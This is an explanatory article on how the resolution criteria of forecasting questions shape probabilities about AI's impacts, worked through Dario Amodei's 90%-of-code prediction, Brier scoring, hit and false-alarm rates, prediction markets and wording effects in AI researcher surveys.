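# How Resolution Criteria Shape Forecasts of AI's Impacts

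## What are resolution criteria?

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the answer to a forecasting question. A forecasting question is a request for the probability that a certain event will happen by a certain date. Forecasters give their probabilities before the outcome is known. Later a judge, which may be a website's staff, an exchange or a panel of experts, applies the rules to what happened and declares the answer. Forecasters call this step resolving the question, and their scores depend on it.

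Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence consists of predictions without resolution criteria. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a well-known one on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and adds, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He then says that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it.

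### Ninety percent of what?

Unlike most predictions, Amodei's has a number and an approximate date. But nobody can grade it as it stands, because he never said whose code he meant or how to measure it.

Journalists differed on whose code Amodei meant. Fortune (2025) wrote of 90% of "all the code produced". Entrepreneur applied the forecast to the code of software engineers in general, and its summary dropped the "may", stating that AI would write all of their code within a year. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research about seven months after the speech, adopts the most generous reading, that Amodei was talking about Anthropic alone. These are very different claims. Google also builds leading models, and according to TechSpot, AI wrote 50% of its code in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. If AI was writing only half of Google's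 code when Amodei's six months ran out, the share across all the world's programmers was almost certainly far below 90%.

Even if the prediction is judged on Anthropic alone, it still needs a rule for which code counts. Redwood Research estimated, from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, that AI wrote something like 50% of the lines the company merged, meaning those accepted into a codebase that other engineers use. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If all code that was at all useful counts, including scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. So for the same company in the same month, the prediction looks false or roughly true depending on whether throwaway scripts count.

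Redwood Research counted merged code and called the prediction probably false. The public scorecard in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists it as missed. But Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

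In October 2026, Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a single change or a set of changes.

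This doesn't overturn the graders' verdict, because Amodei's six months ended in September 2025 and the prospectus describes a month one year later. If a contribution is similar to a merged line, the prediction came true at Anthropic, but late. It is hard to tell whether the two are similar, because the company's people have used several measures. In January 2026 the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives AI's official share of merged code for May 2026 as "more than 80%". The same report puts the code that a typical engineer merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 at 8 times the 2024 level. For the third quarter, Montoro gives the prospectus figure for average daily code per engineer as more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two documents may count different things,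 and an average can be far above a typical value, so a reader outside the company can't tell whether output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.

### From prediction to question

Decision analysts check for this kind of vagueness with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future, down to every keystroke, could answer it without asking what it means. Amodei's sentence fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether a deleted script counts, and who gets credit for a line that Claude wrote and an engineer then rewrote.

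A question that passes the test is usable only if someone also names evidence that will be available when a judge has to decide the answer. Unlike the clairvoyant, the judge cannot look inside Anthropic's private repositories.

The target event is what the asker wants to know about. Operationalization means turning a vague question about that event into one with resolution criteria. The example below is an invented question, with the usual parts, that shows how someone might have operationalized Amodei's prediction in the days after the speech.

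| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Puts the question in one line | Will AI write at least 90% of the code merged at Anthropic in August 2025? |
| Criteria | Set the condition for a yes | Yes if AI systems wrote 90% or more of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared repositories from 1 to 31 August 2025. Otherwise no. |
| Resolution source | Names the dataset, institution, publication or panel whose statement settles the question | A figure that Anthropic publishes in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) or another official document |
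| Deadline | Fixes when forecasting stops and when the evidence must be in | Forecasting closes on 31 July 2025. The figure must appear by 30 September 2025. |
| Fine print | Decides borderline cases in advance | A line counts as AI-written if a model produced it and nobody changed it before merging. Unmerged scripts, synthetic data and code that models generate during their own training do not count. |
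| Fallback | Says what happens if the source fails | If Anthropic publishes no figure, three named software researchers estimate the share by 31 December 2025, and the majority view decides. |

August is the last full month inside Amodei's window. The exclusions in the fine print follow the ones that Redwood Research had to work out when it was already grading the prediction. Redwood also had to decide whether to count code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, and it counted such code if it was the sort of thing a human employee might have written. That choice has a large effect, since AI makes low-value code much easier to produce, which raises AI's share of the total. Partly for this reason, the post's author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive as before when AI wrote 90% of their code. Even a clear answer about lines of code would not test that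 guess.

Metaculus, a forecasting website whose published rules cover most of these parts, compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its reasoning is that if two careful readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them will unfairly get a bad score, and in the meantime the average of their forecasts will be of little use to a reader. The site's administrators therefore follow the written criteria wherever they can, and the background information printed alongside cannot override them. Default rules cover some of the details that question writers leave out. Dates use Coordinated Universal Time unless the writer picks another zone, and if a resolution source disappears, the administrators look for an equivalent unless the writer has ruled that out.

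An author should also say whether the question is about the truth or what the source reports. In the example, Anthropic might publish a figure of 91% and correct it to 70% a year later. If the question is about Anthropic's first published figure, the answer stays yes. If the figure was only a stand-in for the real share, the answer should change. Metaculus allows its staff to re-resolve a question when they find an error.

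On that site, any registered user could have proposed the question. Moderators would have chosen it from the queue and edited it. Once it opened, forecasters would have entered probabilities and revised them as news came in. The site at first hid the community prediction (the median forecast, weighted toward recent forecasts) so that early guesses would not sway other forecasters. After the question closes, an administrator resolves it yes or no, or annuls it, giving neither answer, if nobody can apply the criteria.

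In October 2025 Redwood Research was still urging Anthropic to publish a precise number in a system card or something equally official. The resolution source would therefore probably have failed to settle this question, and the three researchers would have decided it instead. If their estimate had been near 50%, it would have resolved as no.

### Scoring the answer

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

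Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

Redwood Research suggested reading Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six. Put that number on the example question, next to a doubter who said 10%. The question resolves no, so the 65% forecast scores 0.65² = 0.4225 and the doubter scores 0.10² = 0.01. Now suppose the author had written the fine print the other way and let throwaway scripts count, and that this was enough to carry the share past 90%. The question resolves yes. The 65% forecast scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, the doubter scores 0.81, and the ranking has flipped although nobody at Anthropic wrote a single line differently. (In practice a careful doubter would have read the fine print and given a higher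 number.)

The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance of yes is *q* but considers stating some other number *p*. By their own lights they expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster states, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 65% expects a score of 0.2275 if they state 65% and 0.29 if they exaggerate to 90%. A scoring method is called a proper scoring rule if, as here, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

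A single score is weak evidence of skill, since the doubter who forecast 10% may have been lucky, and a track record over many questions is better evidence. The community prediction on Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.108 for questions that resolved in 2021. That is far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, although the figure depends partly on how hard that year's questions were.

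### Where people forecast AI

Most forecasts about AI come from a few websites, markets and research projects, which differ in who takes part and how they reward correct forecasts.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Users state probabilities directly instead of betting against each other. Accurate forecasters earn a public track record and medals, and in some tournaments a share of a cash prize. The site also hires some of its best performers as professional forecasters for paying clients.

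Good Judgment is a company that runs a public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, mostly on geopolitics. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Volunteers can earn the title by doing well on the site, but most superforecasters earned it by finishing a year in the top 2% of a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s.

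Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if the answer to a question is yes. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance of yes is 50% expects to make 20 cents by buying it, and such purchases push the price towards what traders believe. Manifold uses play money and lets almost anyone write a question, and the person who wrote it usually resolves it. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange in the United States, and Polymarket, which operates on a blockchain, use real money, so the wording of their criteria determines who gets paid.

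The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs studies rather than a market. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity's survival. Some questions ran to 2100, too late for the forecasters to receive any prize for accuracy.

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The researchers started the panel because public claims about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts". The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and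 explained their forecasts in writing. All three groups answer questions with the same wording, so a reader can compare their answers directly, whereas traders on a market pick the questions they think they can profit from.

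## How do criteria change a probability?

Forecasters earn their scores from the resolution, which does not always match the event. Call the target event E and a yes resolution R. In the Brier score, *o* is 1 when the judge declares a yes, whether or not E has happened. By the same algebra as before, a forecaster who states *p* therefore expects a score of

(*p* − P(R))² + P(R)(1 − P(R))

This is lowest when *p* = P(R), and it does not include P(E). A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore state the chance that the question resolves yes, even if every reader interprets the number as the chance of the event.

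The same reasoning applies to other proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both rules are proper, and on both sites the "actual outcome" is the answer that the judge declares.

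Traders on a prediction market can also profit from reading the resolution criteria closely. Kalshi settles its bets on the best AI model by the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from anonymous models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*. In August 2025 the day trader Foster McCoy made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against OpenAI's new model, GPT-5. Raab (2025) reports that McCoy had noticed other people misreading an online ranking site. A trader can make that kind of profit without having an opinion about which model is better.

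### From the event to the resolution

There are two ways to get a yes. Either the event happens and the judge recognizes it, or the event doesn't happen and something else satisfies the criteria. Adding the two chances gives

P(R) = P(E)P(R|E) + P(not E)P(R|not E)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(E) is the probability the forecaster gives the event, and P(not E) is 1 minus that. P(R|E), the hit rate, is the chance that the question resolves yes if the event happens, and it falls below 1 when the criteria miss real cases. P(R|not E), the false-alarm rate, is the chance that the question resolves yes if the event does not happen.

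If the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0, then P(R) equals P(E), so the criteria don't change the probability. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2018), Allan Dafoe asks for forecasting targets that nearly meet these conditions, which he calls accurate indicators.

Most criteria don't closely match the question they are meant to settle. Suppose an electricity grid operator wants to know whether AI will cause a major power cut by the end of 2030, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 30%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The operator has drafted two versions of the criteria.

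Under the strict version, only an official report that names AI as a cause counts. If AI does cause a major power cut, the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of such a report, since investigators may take too long or blame the control-room staff. If AI causes no such cut, there is still a 2% chance that investigators wrongly name it. Under the loose version, press reports are enough. Journalists would almost certainly notice a real case, so the forecaster puts the chance of such reports at 90%. But journalists might also blame AI for an outage that began with a worn-out transformer, so the chance is 15% even if AI causes no major power cut.

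| | Official report | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a major cut, and the question resolves yes | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.270 |
| AI causes no major cut, and the question resolves yes anyway | 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014 | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105 |
| Right forecast | 13.4% | 37.5% |

The forecaster has the same beliefs about AI and power grids in both columns, but a reader who saw only the two headline numbers would think they came from two people, the second nearly three times as worried as the first.

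Experiments are needed to measure how much real forecasters adjust to wording, and scoring gives them little incentive to do so. If this forecaster ignores the resolution criteria and states 30% on both questions, the expected Brier score gets worse by (0.30 − 0.134)², or about 0.028, on the strict question and by about 0.006 on the loose one. Luck can easily change the score on a single question by much more than that.

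When forecasters overlook details of the resolution criteria, the person who asked the question may benefit. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a contract on Tradesports, an early prediction market, about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm it, so Tradesports resolved the contract as no. Traders seem to have assumed that confirmation would follow a launch, so their prices were close to P(E). They lost money, but anyone who had wanted a forecast of a launch got a useful one. If the traders had foreseen that the department wouldn't confirm the launch, the price would have correctly predicted how the contract resolved but been nearly useless as a forecast of a launch.

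### Where the hit rate comes from

The 40% in the power-cut example is the product of four chances, one for each main part of the criteria. Suppose AI does cause a major cut. The threshold might be a million people losing power, and the forecaster is 95% sure the cut would be that large. Given that, there is an 80% chance that the resolution source, an official investigating body, publishes a report. The attribution clause, which sets how AI must be shown to have caused the outcome, requires the report to name AI, and the forecaster gives that a 70% chance. There is then a 75% chance that the report appears before the deadline.

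0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.40

No single requirement looks severe, yet together they lose more than half of the real cases.

The deadline is often the cheapest thing to fix. Investigators cannot report by the end of 2030 on a power cut that happens that December. If the author keeps 2030 as the limit for the cut itself but gives investigators two more years to publish, the 75% might rise to 95%. The hit rate is then about 51%, and the right forecast goes from 13.4% to about 17%, assuming the false-alarm rate stays the same. (Questions about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics have a similar lag built in, because the Clay Mathematics Institute makes solvers wait before it awards a prize.)

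The threshold affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the operator cares about outages that hit a million people but the criteria count any that hit a hundred thousand, a small AI-caused outage produces a yes although the target event has not happened, which raises the false-alarm rate. A threshold of ten million would instead lower the hit rate. An attribution clause that demands proof lowers both rates, because it excludes outages that AI did not cause along with some that it did cause but nobody can trace.

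A question's probability can depend heavily on what happens if its resolution source fails. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of them by hand. The expert annulled three because the data did not exist. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted its collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

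The possibility of annulment also changes the right forecast. Forecasters usually earn no score on an annulled question, so they should state the chance of a yes given that the question is not annulled. Suppose the operator's rules annul the strict question if a major power cut goes without an official report, and the forecaster puts the chance of annulment at 25%. The chance of a yes is still 13.4%, but the right forecast is 0.134 / 0.75, or about 18%.

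### What a yes or a no reveals

Once the judge has declared an answer, the operator can use it to update the original 30%. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a yes as

P(E|R) = P(E)P(R|E) / P(R)

and the belief after a no as

P(E|not R) = P(E)(1 − P(R|E)) / (1 − P(R))

For the strict question, these come to 0.12 / 0.134 ≈ 90% and 0.18 / 0.866 ≈ 21%.

| Criteria | Belief before | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
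|---|---|---|---|
| Official report | 30% | 90% | 21% |
| Press reports | 30% | 72% | 5% |

Under strict criteria, a yes is nearly conclusive evidence that the event happened, but a no is only weak evidence that it didn't, because most real cases would have failed to meet the criteria anyway. Under loose criteria, a no is more informative than a yes. If journalists, who readily blame AI, haven't blamed it for any event on that scale by the end of 2030, AI very probably didn't cause one.

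Doctors know this asymmetry from screening tests, where they call the hit rate sensitivity and 1 minus the false-alarm rate specificity. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* gives the example of two fairly accurate tests for a patient whose chance of disease is 50%. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a positive result raises that chance to 97.6%, but a negative result lowers it only to 16.9%. If the two rates are swapped, a positive result raises it only to 83.1%, but a negative result lowers it to 2.4%.

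Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns that a positive result settles the matter only when specificity is extremely high. The press wording has a specificity of 85%, so more than a quarter of its yeses would be false. Trevethan also describes confusing P(R|E) with P(E|R), a mistake that readers of forecasts can easily make. A dog is likely to have four legs, but that doesn't make a four-legged animal likely to be a dog. Similarly, the press wording would give a yes for 90% of real AI power cuts, but a yes would mean only a 72% chance of a real one.

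Stricter criteria make a yes more informative only if they reduce false alarms by a larger proportion than hits. In the strict version, a yes is 20 times as likely if AI caused a major cut as if it didn't (40% against 2%). Suppose the author adds a pointless requirement, such as that the report come out in the first half of a year, and this halves both rates. A yes is still 20 times as likely if AI caused a major cut, so it still raises the belief to 90%. But the chance of a yes has fallen to 6.7%, and a no now leaves the belief at 26%.

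The looser question can be the better one to ask. If the operator gives E a 30% probability, the expected Brier score is 0.21. Learning the answer to the strict question improves this to about 0.155, while learning the answer to the loose question, which uses the press wording, improves it to about 0.104, about twice the gain. The strict wording is better for an operator who needs to be nearly certain before taking an expensive step, such as removing AI from the control room.

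### Working back from a published forecast

Most readers see only the published number and want to know what the forecaster thinks about the event. Rearranging the formula gives

P(E) = (P(R) − P(R|not E)) / (P(R|E) − P(R|not E))

With the numbers from the strict question, this is (0.134 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.30, as it should be. But the reader has to guess the two rates. Here is what a forecast of 13.4% implies about P(E) under nine different guesses:

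| | False-alarm rate 2% | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 25% | 50% | 42% | 23% |
| Hit rate 40% | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Hit rate 60% | 20% | 15% | 7% |

These guesses are all reasonable, and they put the chance of an AI-caused power cut anywhere from 7% to 50%. With a false-alarm rate of 15% and a hit rate of 40%, the formula gives a negative probability, so that pair can't be right for this forecast. If the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, a consistent forecaster who says 13.4% must believe that the false-alarm rate is at most 13.4% and the hit rate is at least 13.4%.

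Epidemiologists use the same equation, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct surveys for errors in a medical test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an East African survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or several times the estimate. Much of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which the researchers estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

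False positives distort a measured rate more when that rate is close to the false-positive rate. In a Covid-19 study in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive, and the test's false-positive rate was about 0.5%. When *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) allowed for uncertainty about the test's accuracy, the probability distribution for the true infection rate had a second peak at zero. Forecasts of rare AI disasters often have the same problem, because a published 2% may be barely higher than the chance that the question resolves yes by mistake.

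Edwards and colleagues think the main obstacle to using the correction is a lack of good information about error rates. This information is harder to get in forecasting than in epidemiology, because researchers can try a rapid test on people whose status they already know, but nobody can repeat 2030 a hundred times to count how often investigators name AI. Forecasters may also disagree about the rates, which can hide a disagreement about the event. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-caused power cut at 10%, but expects a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, should forecast 13.5% on the strict question, almost the same as the forecaster who puts the chance at 30%.

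### How criteria fail

*Best practices for question writing*, by the forecasting project Parallel Forecast, has the most useful list of common mistakes in writing questions about AI. Each mistake distorts some part of the formula.

A term is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable meaning. When Time magazine named the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025, people who had bet on "AI" thought they had won, but Kalshi and Polymarket both decided that naming the people who build AI did not count as naming AI. More than $6 million had gone into the "AI" bet on Polymarket alone, according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*. Where the wording is ambiguous, the hit rate depends on how a judge will read a word, which a forecaster can't work out from knowledge of the subject.

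A question is underspecified when its rules don't cover a possible outcome, even if every word is clear. Parallel Forecast describes a hypothetical question that resolves yes if an article in a reputable journal finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human listeners. In this scenario, a journal then publishes an article showing that the software is better in a few settings and worse in most others. The criteria don't cover this case, so the judge has to invent a rule after the forecasts are in.

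A spurious resolution occurs when the judge applies the rules correctly but the answer is still absurd. For example, "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would have resolved yes if the US government had taken over Ford to rescue its car business, because Ford had a division working on self-driving cars. Such cases are only false positives. Question writers can rule out the ones they think of, but a longer question period leaves more time for one they didn't anticipate.

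A trivial pathway is harder to notice, because the answer may look reasonable. Parallel Forecast gives the example of a question about when an AI will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human. Few researchers were entering the annual competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. If nobody tries, the answer stays no however capable AI has become, and the hit rate falls towards the false-alarm rate. When the two rates are equal, the answer carries no information about the event.

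The choice of resolution source can change a probability. Polymarket's market on which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026 also depends on the Chatbot Arena ranking. According to the rules reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, the final tiebreak is alphabetical order, which would put Google ahead of xAI. An exact tie is unlikely, but even without one, traders are forecasting a leaderboard, and the company with the best model for a given purpose may not top it. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators consider whether naming a source would make people forecast that source more than the true answer.

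Thresholds fail when they make the answer nearly certain. For example, the world was certain to spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in 2020. A small change in a threshold can also matter a lot near the extremes. AI might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, because of a few odd occupations that reveal little about AI. Bosse and colleagues therefore want questions whose forecasts don't cluster near 0% or 100%.

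The Future of Humanity Institute agenda goes further and says that people learn more from a question the closer its probability is to 50%. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but probability alone isn't enough to judge a question. A coin toss has a 50% chance of landing heads and reveals nothing about AI. The agenda also makes an exception for long shots, since people would learn a great deal from a yes that almost everyone thought impossible.

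Rewards cause the last kind of failure. Parallel Forecast points out that forecasters do best to give the end of the world the lowest possible probability, whatever they believe, because nobody could collect on a yes. Rewards can also tempt people to bring about the outcome they have bet on. Gil describes a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, where deleted tweets reduced the count. During a livestream, someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, and several traders made over $10,000 each. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) identified traders who held contracts on an asset's price and traded the asset just before settlement to move the price that decided their payout.

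AI markets have similar weak points. By Raab's account, people traded about $20 million on them in part of August 2025, and both Kalshi and Polymarket have used a leaderboard based on public votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that people could manipulate such rankings in favor of nearly every model tested. AI companies already had reasons to want their models ranked high, and bettors now have a reason to want the same for the models they bet on. The false-alarm rate of such a question therefore depends partly on its wording, but will also tend to rise with the money at stake.

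Giving a judge the freedom to follow the spirit of a question can fix one failure but make another worse. The judge could refuse to count Ford as an AI lab or to reward a bought leaderboard position, but forecasters would then have to predict the judge's decision as well as what happens in the world. Gil suggests leaving some of this freedom when an author can't find wording that is both precise and faithful to the target event.

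## How far do forecasts move when only the wording changes?

The forecaster in the power-cut example had a good reason to give two different numbers, since the two sets of criteria could lead to different answers. Measuring how far forecasts move when the criteria differ little or not at all requires asking similar people differently worded questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has done this since 2016 in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences.

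### Every task or every occupation

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would outperform people at everything, giving random subsets of them different versions of the question. The task version was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation version was about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than a human. In both versions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury duty, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

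*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey of 352 researchers, calls the two questions "logically similar". The answers were 77 years apart. AI Impacts asked both questions again in 2022, when 738 researchers took part, and in 2023, when 2,778 did. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates:

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
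|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

AI Impacts calculated these dates by fitting a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each researcher gave, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are not a middle respondent's answers, though commentators often call them medians. Averaging the curves gives a lot of weight to people who think the event will never happen. If a fifth of respondents say never, the rest must average 62.5% before the whole group reaches 50%. Part of the gap could therefore come from a minority who think some jobs will always need a person.

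The order of the dates is more surprising than the size of the gap. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in 2023 the researchers put it 69 years later.

The two versions also differed in more than their definitions. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The occupation version came after questions that the task version lacked, about when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and which job would be among the last to go. Grace and colleagues suggest two more explanations, based on their question testing. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks",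 or they may answer about adoption despite the instructions. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

The survey also allowed a third, indirect estimate, which came out close to the task version. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered since they joined it. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) extrapolate those rates and get a median of 19 more years, while the direct questions gave 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation.

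### A year or a probability

The same surveys include a cleaner test, in which the event stays the same. AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with a settled belief should describe the same probability curve either way.

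In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents asked to name years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities put it 34 years away. The gap was in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts doesn't know which method is more accurate, so it weights them equally, and its headline date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

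Changing the wording doesn't always shift forecasts measurably. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts (p = 0.882).

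The raw answers agree less well for the distant future. Members of the public who named years gave a median of 2075 for a 90% chance, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues note that people asked for years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early. On a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that cannot accurately name a year for a 90% chance, because they think the chance will never exceed 75%.

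### Percentages or odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey it ran alongside the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than before and a third of the odds listed for a newborn becoming president.

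The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A better experiment would also show some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and show others only everyday risks before asking them for odds.

The format may matter by itself. A person who considers extinction extremely unlikely has to type a string of zeros to say so in percent, and may settle for 1% or 2%. For odds, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the bigger number for the bigger risk. A very worried participant who made this mistake would have entered a very large X, and the institute would have recorded an extinction risk near zero.

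An institute employee commented under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect hundreds of times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

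Forecasts seem to move much less with the wording of AI Impacts' questions about extinction. In 2023, each researcher answered one of three versions, all asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
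| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust across these versions and a fourth question about "extremely bad" outcomes. This is true of the wordings AI Impacts tried, but all of them asked for percentages, so they could not have revealed an effect like the one in the institute's survey. Grace and colleagues accept that this effect may have influenced their respondents to some extent. They doubt that more examples of rare events would lower the answers radically, since researchers who had thought more about the issue gave higher numbers, with a median of 9% against 5%. But people already worried about AI probably also think about it more.

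The question about loss of control also produced a small contradiction. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. But its mean was 3.2 points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, found the same order (20.5% against 15.7%).

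Some wording changes have no visible effect. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research. For some respondents, it added work on bias to the examples. The answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.564).

### Why wording matters

Psychologists have several explanations for these effects. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of A rather than B is

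*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Naming specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to raise *s*, the perceived strength of the evidence, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. If the evidence for A seems a ninth as strong as the evidence for B, A gets a probability of 10%. If a more detailed description of A makes its evidence seem twice as strong, that probability rises to 18%.

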